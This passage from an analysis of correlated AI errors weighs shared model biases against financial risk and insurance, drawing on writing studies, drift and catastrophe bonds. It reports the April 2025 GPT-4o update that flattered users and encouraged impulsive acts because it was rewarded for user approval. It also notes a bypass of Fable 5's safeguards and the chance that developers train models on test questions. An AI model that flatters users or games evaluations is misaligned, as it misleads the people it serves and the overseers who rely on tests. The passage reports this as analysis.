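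But if the random errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.1, perhaps because every valuation relies on the same month's auction prices, the shared part of the error has a standard deviation of about 1.6%. That is nearly eight times the bias, and valuing more cars that month doesn't reduce it. If each month's shared error is independent of the last, these errors average out over time, and the standard deviation of their average falls to the size of the bias after about 63 months. A bias therefore matters most when the shared factor changes often. If the factor changed daily, the errors would average down to the size of the bias in about two months, but if it changed yearly, like the economy in the one-factor model, this would take about 63 years.

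When organisations use several models, b is the average of the models' biases. Diversification helps if some models overvalue cars and others undervalue them, but not if they all have the same bias.

Studies of correlation can miss a bias completely. For example, Ross and colleagues fitted a separate line to each model's trades, and the line's intercept absorbed any constant excess. If all seven models had bought 50 shares too many in every scenario, the variance floor would still have been 0.010. Their simulated markets are better suited to finding a bias, because there they measured how far the price was from the asset's true value.

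A steady bias is easy to correct once someone has measured it, at least when the output is a number, because the lender can lower every valuation by 0.2%. Until then, the bias acts like the unknown error rate in the earlier example with ten lenders.

### How many decisions it takes to notice a change

Suppose the error rate of a payslip model rises from 5% to 6%. A lender compares a sample of decisions from before the change with an equally large one from after it. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of decisions it needs in each sample is about

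(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.01² ≈ 8,150

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the chosen rates of false alarms and detection. The formula divides by the square of the change, so detecting a small change takes many decisions. A rise from 5% to 5.5% would take about 31,000 decisions in each sample. If the error rate jumped to 50%, about 20 would be enough.

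A lender that processes 500 applications a month would need more than 16 months of decisions after the change, while ten such lenders pooling their records would need less than two months. Pooling works this well only if the lenders have different applicants. If all ten received the same applications and their copies made identical errors, the pooled records would contain no more information than one lender's. Someone also has to know the right answer for every decision in the samples.

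Version changes are easier to detect because a lender can run the old and new versions on the same payslips. If the new version made all the old mistakes and also failed on another 1% of payslips, a test with about 800 payslips would have an 80% chance of revealing the change. The test would need more payslips if the new version also corrected some old mistakes. It can't detect changes in the inputs.

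If a model is biased from the first day, the lender has no earlier period to compare with. It would have to check the model's answers against another source, and if that source is a second model, it may have the same bias.

### Shared biases in writing

Some of the best measurements of a shared bias come from research on AI-assisted writing. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph for each participant, based on a rating, a few notes or the participant's own text, and the participant could edit the result. A separate group of 10,017 readers judged both paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

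On a scale of 0 to 100, AI assistance made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. The average size of the shift across 20 such measures was 8.8 points for Claude, 8.7 for DeepSeek and 8.6 for ChatGPT. No two models produced significant shifts in opposite directions on any measure, so dividing the writers among three companies' models did little to cancel the bias.

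The standard deviation of the writers' perceived confidence also fell, from 24.1 points when they wrote alone to 20.5 with AI, which is a drop of about 28% in variance. Anyone who looked only at variance would have concluded that AI had reduced the problem, even though the average had moved by nearly eight points.

Not all of these shifts are errors. Most writers were happy to seem clearer, but they generally didn't want to seem more extreme. Even so, they edited the AI's paragraphs only 23% of the time. In a follow-up experiment, warnings about the distortions had no reliable effect on how often people edited. Having people approve each text before it goes out may therefore provide little protection against this kind of bias.

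Correcting the bias was also harder than adjusting a car's valuation. Röttger and colleagues told the models to preserve the writer's position, but this didn't significantly reduce the added extremity. They then had a model generate several paragraphs and used software trained on readers' ratings to choose the one closest to the writer's position. This cut the added extremity from 7.4 to 3.4 points, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's text to their own fell from 59% to 49%. A developer that made this correction would risk losing users to one that didn't.

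*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) examined the style of AI drafts after people had edited them. People made different changes, but they all left the same AI style in place. This is close to what the formula describes, since individual edits average out over many texts, leaving the shared style.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, also found a common direction, in student essays. They gave three models 86 essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, along with the expert feedback the students had received. The students' own revisions had changed the essays' meaning slightly and in many directions, while all three models changed it more and in the same direction.

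But the direction of a bias may depend on the task. Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users of AI than among people who had no access to it. In Röttger and colleagues' study, AI made writers seem more extreme, possibly because they had stated an opinion before the AI wrote anything. Participants in the happiness study also chose how much to use AI, so those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. If the direction varies between tasks, no single correction will work for all of them.

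Peer review is an example closer to a decision, and it shows how a constant bias can do less harm in a competition when it affects every competitor equally. Abdulhai and colleagues report that a detection tool classed 21% of the 75,000 reviews for a major AI conference in 2026 as AI-generated, and that such reviews gave scores one point higher on average. If AI had written every review and added one point to each paper's score, the ranking would not have changed. The bias distorts the ranking because only some papers get an AI reviewer.

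AI assistance may also change what people think. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments with 2,582 people, whose attitudes shifted after they wrote about social issues with suggestions from a deliberately biased AI. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* says that if many people used one biased model, it could sway a whole population's position on a policy. Because the researchers built the bias in, the experiments are evidence that a biased assistant can shift attitudes, not that any current product does.

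### Drift through new versions and feedback

One bias in word choice has lasted long enough for researchers to track its rise and fall. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, most famously "delve". In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for these words in unscripted podcasts, and they later extended their data to April 2026. They estimated how often people would have used each word without ChatGPT by combining data on other words that had followed a similar trend earlier.

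In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than this estimate between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Its use peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below the estimate in the last six months of the data. The decline began around the time OpenAI replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o for free users, when the public was also learning to recognise "delve" as a sign of AI writing. Newer models used the word less and some speakers may have started to avoid it, but the data can't separate these two effects. Other words that ChatGPT favoured, including "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common.

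People seldom notice this kind of influence. Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used particular synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%, but only 15 participants had noticed anything about its vocabulary.

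People can pick up errors from AI that do more harm than choosing "delve" over "explore". In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer on about 33% of trials when the AI's answer differed from theirs and on 0.3% when it matched, and working with the AI made their judgements more biased. If a developer trains the next model on such judgements, that model will learn some of the bias.

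How far such a loop goes depends on how much bias each version inherits. Suppose every new version adds a bias of 0.2% and inherits half of its predecessor's. The total goes from 0.2% to 0.3% to 0.35% and levels off at 0.4%. If each version inherits 90%, the total levels off at 2%. It grows without limit only if each version inherits all of its predecessor's bias or more. The decline in the use of "delve" suggests a loop can also reverse once people recognise what is happening.

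Ross and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in medical billing, although they have no data on it. A hospital's AI learns to describe treatments in ways that bring higher payments, and the insurer's AI responds by refusing more claims. Each side then adapts to the other, so bills and refusals could both keep rising without either system breaking down.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

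A new version of a model can change its bias for all users within days. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that caused ChatGPT to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

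By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But flattery makes people like a model more, so the flaw could look like an improvement in a trial that measured their approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests it used to approve releases specifically measured flattery.

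On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison likened OpenAI's account to a good report on an outage. The comparison fits OpenAI's response best, because the company could give the dates, suggest a cause and restore the old version. Banks can't go back to last year's borrowers in the same way. The flaw itself was less like an outage, because every user knows something is wrong during an outage, but a user who receives unearned praise may simply be pleased. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. If the update had made the model only slightly more flattering, it might have stayed in use much longer.

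### Sudden events that affect many users

On June 12, 2026, the AI company Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers, three days after releasing them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that an order to cut off all foreign nationals arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it shut off access for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported the next day that Fable 5 was available worldwide again.

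Like a default, the suspension happened on a specific date, and the people it affected knew about it. But it was a loss of access rather than an error, since it didn't require either model to give a wrong answer. Anthropic's other models kept working, so customers who could switch to one had an alternative. An order covering all of the company's models would have left those customers dependent on other developers.

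The suspension also led to a small, lasting change in how Fable 5 behaves. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks their method in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. When the filter blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8. A customer might therefore get different results on some tasks after the suspension, even if the model's weights were unchanged.

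Shared errors can be sudden too. Ross and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms with similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. Falling prices made that failure visible immediately.

The same flaw can look steady or sudden depending on when the inputs that trigger it arrive. A model that can't read a certain payslip layout has that flaw from the day it is released. If a few employers use the layout, each lender makes an occasional mistake. But if a large payroll company adopts the layout on January 1, all ten lenders start making the mistake on the same day.

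### Slow deterioration in finance

Loans can also go bad slowly. Rating agencies often downgrade a struggling company in several steps before it defaults. Its bonds usually lose value along the way, so investors who trade them see a loss well before the company misses a payment.

In the years before 2007, American lenders loosened their standards for subprime mortgages, accepting smaller deposits and less proof of income. Rising house prices hid much of the damage, because borrowers who fell behind could often refinance or sell. The quality of the average loan drifted down while recorded losses stayed low. This drift also helps explain why the default probabilities used in the mortgage ratings were too low.

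Banks also use the term "model risk" for the danger that a faulty model will lead them into bad decisions. American supervisors issued guidance in 2011 telling banks to keep comparing their models' predictions with actual outcomes. International accounting standards that took effect in 2018 require lenders to allow for expected losses before a borrower misses a payment, and to allow more once the borrower's credit has worsened significantly.

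Gradualness alone therefore doesn't distinguish AI errors from financial losses. But financial losses usually end up in somebody's accounts, even though the slow deterioration behind them can go unnoticed until much too late, while many AI errors are never recorded that way. The decline in mortgage standards, for example, eventually produced missed payments, each with a date, an amount and a creditor.

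### Who records the loss

Suppose the payslip model overstates some applicants' incomes. The lender gives them loans they can't afford, some of them default, and the defaults appear in its accounts. Now suppose the model understates the incomes of people with two jobs by the same amount. The lender turns away people who would have repaid, and nothing in its accounts shows the lost business. The two biases are equally large and equally gradual, but only the first leaves a record. (Lenders that relied on human judgement had the same problem.)

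A loss can also be sudden and still go unrecorded, as these examples show:

| | Somebody records the loss | Nobody records the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | A company's bonds lose value as its rating falls | A model is a little too strict with good applicants for years |
| Sudden | A borrower defaults | An overnight update makes a model reject another 1% of good applicants |

Investors can respond to a company's slow decline when its rating falls. The exact date of the overnight update doesn't help the applicants who lose out after it, because nobody connects their rejections with the update. The lack of a record is therefore a more important difference from finance than gradualness. Gradualness still makes the problem worse, because it removes the clear before-and-after contrast that might have led somebody to investigate.

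Each party has only part of the information. The applicant sees one rejection, the lender sees whether approved borrowers repay, and the developer may see requests from many lenders but usually not the outcomes. *Playing with the dials of belief* points out that researchers and consumers have little insight into how AI providers choose their assistants' settings, how often they change them and what the combined effects are. A bondholder, by contrast, can look up a company's rating and the date it last changed.

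This gap is partly a matter of choice, because AI systems can log every decision and developers can rerun old inputs on new versions. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it was adding tests for flattery to its release process. Such tests would show when flattery rose and by how much, which an insurer would also need to know before paying a claim for model drift. Lenders can't test for wrongly rejected borrowers using repayment records alone. They would have to check a sample of rejections by hand, or lend to some applicants the model rejected and see whether they repaid.

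## Does any market price or absorb correlated AI errors?

Insurers already sell policies that pay when an AI system makes mistakes, and some cover drift. A lender can therefore get a quote for covering errors in its payslip model. But if an insurer covers a thousand lenders that all use the same model, one bad update could lead to a thousand claims. Current policies mostly price each client's errors separately and do little to price the errors that clients share.

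### What a price for shared risk does

In finance, people can learn of a shared risk from its price, and those who add to the risk pay while those who bear it are paid. Even a price based on a rough estimate can be a useful warning, because whoever sets it loses money by being too optimistic. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from nuclear power. Insurers estimated about one serious incident every 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the time estimated one every 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude.

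The charge depends on how much a holding adds to the risk that everyone shares. Investors demand a higher return from a share that moves closely with the rest of the market, and an insurer could treat AI models in the same way. Take the earlier market in which one model has half the deployments and five others have a tenth each, with Chen's correlations of 0.80 between copies and 0.42 between different models. A new deployment of the most popular model would have an average correlation of 0.61 with the existing deployments. For one of the smaller models, the average would be about 0.46. A charge proportional to this correlation would be a third higher for the popular model, which might lead some organisations to choose another. (These figures assume that every deployment answers the same questions.)

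Catastrophe bonds are an example of a market pricing a risk and paying investors to bear it. Investors receive interest but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens, and the insurer uses that money to pay claims. A hurricane can damage most of the houses a Florida insurer covers but has little effect on a large pension fund's other investments. A risk that is systematic for one insurer can therefore be close to idiosyncratic for investors worldwide, who can bear it more cheaply.

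### Cover that nobody has priced

Insurers already carry a good deal of AI risk through policies written without AI in mind, which the industry calls silent cover. If an accountant relies on a model's wrong answer and a client sues, the insurer may have to pay under the accountant's ordinary liability policy, even though the premium was set without considering AI. Trout and colleagues report that silent cover made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which sells AI insurance.) Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) cites a survey by the insurance broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already had losses linked to AI.

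Silent cover can absorb losses, but it doesn't price the risk. An insurer that doesn't know which models its clients use can't charge more to those using a popular one, so it earns nothing for the extra risk. The risk may also be concentrated, since three developers' models account for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI-related losses from ordinary policies. Verisk, which publishes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 1, 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a broader exclusion in late 2025 for policies that protect company directors and professionals. An exclusion is a crude warning because it applies equally to a firm with a rare, well-tested model and a firm with a popular, untested one, leaving both to bear their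 own losses.

Even Trout and colleagues, who want insurers to cover far more AI risk, advise them for now to exclude losses that start with a failure at the company supplying the model. Those are the losses most likely to reach many clients at once. The exclusion would be hard to enforce without detailed logs, because the insurer couldn't tell whether an error came from the model or the client's own system.

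### What AI insurance covers

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 threats, from hallucination (a model presenting false statements as fact) to deepfake fraud, with 26 items from the insurance market. Fourteen of the items expressly cover AI, six are older types of policy that may cover it without mentioning it, and six are exclusions or expected exclusions. For each of the 1,430 pairs of threat and item, three people used public material to record whether the item covered the threat, excluded it, left coverage unclear or did not address it.

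Leung and colleagues found a position in 461 cases, of which 243 were coverage, 127 were unclear and 91 were exclusions. W. R. Berkley's form excluded 39 of the 55 threats. Verisk's form excluded only three on a narrow reading, though Leung and colleagues expect it to exclude more in practice.

These counts describe what insurers advertise, not what they would pay. Leung and colleagues recorded hallucination as covered if a product page mentioned it, even though the contract might contain exceptions, so they call their count of covered threats an upper bound. The count also doesn't measure how much money is available, because a small policy counts as much as a large one.

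Leung and colleagues surveyed the insurance market as of May 2026 and found eight products described as covering hallucination and seven described as covering drift. They judge both risks insurable when they arise in one deployment at a time. But they found no public product that covered the losses one model's failure could cause across many insurers' clients. The wording of a few policies left unclear whether a single client could recover its share of such a loss. Reinsurance contracts are often private, so some company may carry more of this risk than the public material indicates.

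Munich Re, a large reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), has offered AI cover since 2018 under the name aiSure. An AI vendor promises its customers that a model will perform to an agreed standard, and Munich Re backs the promise. The cost of the cover rises with the volume of use, each guarantee has a limit, and regular reports help Munich Re notice when several guaranteed models start to fall short.

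This arrangement suits gradual decline better than most insurance does, because the parties have to agree in advance on what counts as adequate performance and then measure it. If the payslip model's error rate rose from 5% to 6%, a guarantee set at 5% could lead to a claim for a drift that would otherwise go unnoticed. However, a limit on each guarantee doesn't limit how many guarantees can fail together. Pricing by volume also reflects only a vendor's own use of a model, not how many others rely on the same one. Leung and colleagues, who saw Munich Re's public descriptions but not its contracts, conclude that such features don't solve the concentration problem for the market as a whole.

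Developers absorb one kind of correlated loss. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud promise to protect some customers against copyright claims over their models' output, so a flaw that led to many such claims would cost the developer money. These promises are narrow because a developer has little reason to accept unlimited liability for what its customers do with a model.

### Why a shared failure is hard to insure

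Accumulation risk is an insurer's exposure to many claims from one event. Leung and colleagues use six criteria to explain why insurers will cover an individual hallucination but not the accumulation that a widely used model could cause:

| Criterion | Hallucination in one deployment | Failure of a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Met | Met |
| Insurers can estimate their likelihood and size | Met | Partly met |
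| One client's loss is independent of another's | Met | Not met |
| The largest possible loss has a limit | Met | Not met |
| Both sides can accept the premium | Met | Not met |
| Clients don't cause the loss deliberately or through reduced care | Met | Met |

Leung and colleagues also quote remarks that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon made to the Financial Times. He said that insurers could absorb a very large loss from one client but couldn't easily price an AI provider's mistake that creates "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". ("Systemic" here means only that the losses reach many clients.)

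Suppose an insurer sells $1 million of cover to each of 1,000 lenders that share a model. In an ordinary year, 3% of them claim the full amount, so the expected cost is $30,000 per policy. There is also a one-in-200 chance each year that the model fails so badly that all of them claim. This adds only about $5,000 to the expected cost of a policy, but the insurer now needs access to $1 billion. If investors charge 10% a year to make that money available, that adds $100,000 per policy. Few lenders would pay the resulting premium of about $135,000, nearly three-quarters of which covers access to money that will probably never be needed.

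A reinsurer that also covers other risks could charge less. If the same $1 billion backed ten unrelated disasters, each with a one-in-200 chance of using all of it, two would happen in the same year only about once in 900 years. That would cut the cost of the money to about $10,000 per policy and the premium to about $45,000. So a premium that both sides can accept is less clearly impossible than Leung and colleagues suggest, at least for losses of this size. Trout and colleagues think that private markets could cover catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with some strain. But the saving depends on AI failures being unrelated to the other risks, and a failure serious enough to bring down the shares of AI companies would cause many investors to lose money on both those shares and the reinsurance.

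An insurer can limit its largest possible loss by capping each policy and selling fewer of them, so the judgement that this loss has no limit also needs qualifying. The remaining loss falls on clients who couldn't buy cover.

The table's hallucination column may be too optimistic. If the 1,000 lenders run one model, they might all have a 1% chance of making a claim or all have a 5% chance, like the uncertain error rate in the earlier example. A premium based on the average would leave the insurer about $20 million short if the true figure is 5%. Even ordinary hallucination insurance therefore carries some shared risk, although the insurer can raise its premiums the next year.

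### The missing trigger

Some catastrophe bonds use a parametric trigger, a measurable event that releases payment without proof of individual loss. A hurricane bond might pay once the wind speed at certain weather stations passes a set level. Leung and colleagues say there is no bond on AI model failures because there is no accepted trigger. They suggest several candidates, such as an outage, the withdrawal of a model version, or total claims above some threshold, but an outage or a withdrawal may not match what clients lose. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk.

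Recent events show how large the mismatch could be. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 would have triggered a bond on withdrawn versions, although probably few users could have shown a financial loss. Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 would have triggered a bond on suspended models, although the suspension didn't depend on the model having made an error. A payslip model that slowly got worse would have triggered neither bond, however much it cost the lenders.

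A developer also decides when to withdraw a version, whereas nobody controls the wind. If a withdrawal triggered a large and embarrassing payout, the developer would have a reason to repair the model quietly instead.

A trigger based on total claims would track losses more closely, but it would delay payment until the claims came in and require insurers to establish which claims came from the same model failure.

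Alternatively, an independent tester could measure errors directly by putting the same few thousand questions to a model every month, and the bond could pay if the error rate passed a set level. But a developer might train the model on the questions, and the model's errors on the test might not rise when its errors on payslips did. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* reports a similar objection from Ed Pocock, head of cyber security at the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. He says standard tests indicate what a model can do under controlled conditions, but insurers need to know how and how often it fails.

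Restricted access to AI models is a further problem for reinsurers. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and limited who could use it. Pocock points out that such restrictions keep the most capable models from the people reinsurers rely on to evaluate them.

### Cyber catastrophe bonds

Investors already carry a risk that resembles the failure of a shared model. In 2025, the reinsurer Hannover Re renewed a bond that provides $20 million against accumulated losses from a sustained cloud outage, according to Insurance Journal's *Hannover Re Renews Cloud Outage Catastrophe Bond, Structured by Parametrix* (2025). Many companies depend on the same cloud provider, so a long outage harms them at the same time. Correlation alone therefore doesn't stop investors from buying such a bond.

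The comparison is less helpful for wrong answers than for outages. A monitoring company can time an outage, and modellers can check their models against past ones. Mican's *What recent cyber incidents really taught us about cyber catastrophe risk* says that Moody's, which sells models of cyber risk, did this with an Amazon Web Services outage of about 14 hours in October 2025. An AI model that gives wrong answers keeps running, so its failure may have no agreed start or end. The $20 million bond is also small, since dividing it among 1,000 companies would give each $20,000.

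Claude Mythos gave investors in cyber bonds a new reason to worry, because similar models could help attackers once they become widely available. Willard (2026), in *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*, reports that the investment manager Man Group offered reassurance, noting that existing bonds pay out according to the loss from a single event, and only after that loss passes a high threshold. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, had earlier explained that investors generally want exposure only to rare, extreme cyber events.

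But these features protect investors by leaving more of the loss with insurers. Suppose a bond starts paying when one event costs an insurer more than $500 million. Ten separate attacks that cost $100 million each would cost the insurer $1 billion, and the investors would lose nothing. A flaw in a shared model that cost 5,000 clients $50,000 each would total $250 million, which is also below the threshold. Man Group's assessment was about attacks made with AI. A bond written for cyber attacks might not count a model's wrong answers as an event.

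*ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Evans, 2026) reported on September 7 that there had so far been no new cyber catastrophe bonds in 2026 in the main format that large investors can resell. Evans attributed this to wider conditions in insurance and reinsurance. According to the article's headline, Brittany Baker of the cyber risk modelling company CyberCube sees AI risk as "a future factor".

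Later that month, the Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics published a joint analysis of how AI and supply chains create new pathways for risk. Willard (2026), in *Interconnected systemic risks highlight need to expand ILS capacity*, presents it as a case for more investment in insurance-linked securities, such as catastrophe bonds. A need for more capacity doesn't show that investors have supplied it. Swiss Re also manages funds that invest in these securities, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

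Singh's *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* describes plans for catastrophe bonds that could cover one data centre or a group of them for up to $1 billion, mainly against disasters such as earthquakes and hurricanes. Bloomberg's *Ex-Credit Suisse Team Plans $1 Billion Fund for Data Center Risk* reports that the fund's managers expect returns above 15%. These investments might pay to rebuild a data centre after a tornado, but they wouldn't compensate a lender for wrong answers from a model running in it, so newspaper reports of bonds for "AI risk" can be misleading.

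### Unpriced risk in finance

Finance doesn't price shared risk especially well either. Before 2008, investors and rating agencies greatly underestimated the shared risk in pools of mortgage securities. The insurer AIG collected premiums for protection against losses on such securities, then needed a government rescue. The premiums were too low and made the securities seem safer than they were. A wrong price can do more harm than no price if people trust it and therefore take on extra risk.

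Even an accurate price covers only the losses of the people who trade. A bank's bondholders demand interest for the risk that the bank won't repay them, but they don't demand extra for the harm to a shop that loses its credit line when the bank fails, or to the workers the shop then dismisses. Much of the cost of a financial crisis falls on people like these, so no market price fully includes it. The comparison with AI holds well here, because insurance for the ten lenders would pay for their own losses but not for what an applicant loses when all ten wrongly reject them.

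The comparison holds less well for correcting mistakes. Credit traders could see that the Gaussian copula implied different correlations for different slices of one pool, and that the cost of protection rose in 2007. The prices had been wrong, but they were a public record that could reveal the error. Organisations that rely on the same AI model have no such record.

### How long the gap might last

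The absence of an AI bond in 2026 is weak evidence that there will never be one, because other insurance markets took many years to develop. Cyber insurance premiums rose from $3.9 billion in 2017 to an estimated $15.3 billion in 2024, according to Man Group figures cited by Artemis, a news service that covers catastrophe bonds. Cyber catastrophe bonds appeared only in 2023. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers withdrew so much terrorism cover that major construction projects stopped until governments intervened, as Trout and colleagues recount. The first bond devoted solely to terrorism came from the British reinsurer Pool Re in 2019, according to AXA IM Alts' *More diverse ILS landscape not necessarily more diversified portfolios*.

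Better data may help. Reinsurance News reports that the Swiss Re Institute considers data on AI losses very limited but expects them to improve. Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, examined four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* says reported cases grew by 29.7% to 62.2% a year, depending on the database. Eling warns against reading these rates as estimates of insured losses, because they also reflect wider use of AI and changes in reporting.

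Eling thinks insurers can manage operational errors with clear causes and limited losses, but that losses are much harder to insure when responsibility is unclear or when a failure affects many organisations at once. He recommends narrow cover, low limits and prices based on scenarios. This would let insurers start offering cover before they have a long claims history, but the price of covering widespread failures would depend heavily on which scenarios they chose.

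Claims data for AI models also lose their value quickly. Insurers can still use records of a 1950 hurricane to estimate the risk to a coastal town, but they may learn little about a new model from claims against the one it replaced. Trout and colleagues say that such data become outdated within months, so they want insurers to use test results as a partial substitute. A test can measure how often a payslip model errs, but it can't measure how much each error will cost or how many clients will claim.

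They believe that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry cooperates. Even then, the shared part of the risk could remain largely uninsured. In a report from early 2026, Gallagher Re warns that flaws in widely used models could cause simultaneous losses across industries (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*). Its advice to reinsurers, according to The Royal Gazette, includes treating AI as a risk to the whole market and limiting their total exposure. Those limits would protect reinsurers by leaving more of the loss to others.

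Leung and colleagues expect the market to develop in much the same way. They predict that insurers will first cap their total losses from one provider's failure or exclude those losses altogether, while some industries may set up member-owned insurers. They expect a catastrophe bond later and a government guarantee last. They would consider their view refuted if a major provider's failure caused widespread losses without seriously disrupting insurers.

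Even an insurance market with years of experience can leave most losses uncovered. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that cyber insurance covers only 1% to 10% of all cyber losses.

### Harms without a claim

Insurers can price a harm only if someone is likely to file a claim for it. Trout and colleagues say that existing AI incident databases include diffuse harms to society that insurers can't cover because nobody can sue over them.

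Some harms go unclaimed only because the victims don't know about them. If a regulator compared the ten lenders' records and found that their shared model had unlawfully rejected a group of applicants, the lenders could face many lawsuits at once. An insurer could try to price that risk, but it would have to estimate the chance of discovery as well as the size of the harm.

Other harms are too small for anyone to pursue. A pricing model that overcharged a million people by $20 each would cost them $20 million in total, but few would spend time recovering their share. A court or regulator can sometimes handle all the cases together, and the company would then have a loss to insure. But a court is unlikely to award damages for the effect Röttger and colleagues measured, in which AI assistance made writers seem slightly more extreme, even if it affected millions of people.

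The gap between harm and claims may already distort the data. In a companion study, *Coverage Without Casualties?*, Leung and colleagues compared their list of threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat, while seven covered model drift, which had no recorded incidents. An insurer that set premiums by counting recorded incidents would charge nothing for drift. Drift may be rare, but people harmed by a slowly worsening model may never know it, whereas fraud victims usually discover that their money is gone.

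A loss on shares shows up in their price without anyone filing a claim, so markets can price the risk of a recession even though nobody is legally liable for one. But the ten lenders' insurance premiums will reflect the harm to wrongly rejected applicants only if those applicants can find out what happened and get compensation.

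## Which of finance's remedies carry over to AI

Besides insuring against a shared risk, banks spread their lending, hedge, hold capital, limit how much they lend to any one borrower, and test themselves against imagined disasters. Each remedy works only under certain conditions, which AI models don't always meet. AI developers also have a remedy that banks lack, because they can often repair every copy of a model at once.

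### Diversification

A bank that spreads its money over many loans gets the average result automatically, because gains and losses add up in its accounts. With AI models, someone has to decide how to combine the answers. A lender can average three models' valuations of a car, but if the models disagree about whether to approve an applicant, it needs a rule for choosing one answer.

A majority vote among several models can be less accurate than the best model alone. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions, two others are each right 75% of the time, and all three err independently. The majority is right only about 92% of the time, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote the best one. If all three models were right 85% of the time and still erred independently, the majority would be right about 94% of the time.

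Chen tested all 455 possible groups of three from 15 language models. On average, the majority vote scored 2 percentage points below the group's best member on a mixture of easier tests and 10 points below on the harder MMLU-Pro. Groups whose errors overlapped less seemed to do somewhat better on the harder test, but the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Diversification helped when the models were about equally accurate. Their combined answers beat repeated answers from the best model by the 2.7 points reported earlier, with a range of 1 to 5 points depending on how Chen split the data. So a lender that wants this benefit has to measure each model's accuracy on the lender's own task before combining their answers.

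The potential gain is much larger. On MMLU-Pro, the best model was right 85% of the time, but for 97% of the questions at least one of the 15 models was right. Getting from 85% to 97% would require knowing which model to trust on each question. Chen tried four automatic ways of choosing a model, all on the easier tests, and none reliably beat using the best model every time. One used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to choose based on a summary of every model's strengths, but GPT-5-mini picked the same model for every question.

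A second model can also save money if the lender uses it only when the first model's answers are inconsistent. Chen had the cheap GPT-5-nano answer each question five times and passed the questions on which its answers varied most to Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. This was 11 points more accurate than passing on randomly chosen questions at the same cost. But the method misses any error that the cheap model repeats all five times. If it misreads the payslips of people with two jobs the same way every time, its answers agree and those payslips are never passed to the second model.

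Changing supplier may leave many of the old errors in place, since errors correlate almost as strongly between developers as within one. The cause may also lie outside the models. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of a forum of officials and companies noted that shared dependencies can lead to correlated failures between firms that use different models. Two lenders with different models might use the same software to scan payslips, and if it drops a line, both models will get the income wrong. A lender can check before it switches by running the old and new systems on payslips with known incomes and counting the errors they share.

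### Hedging

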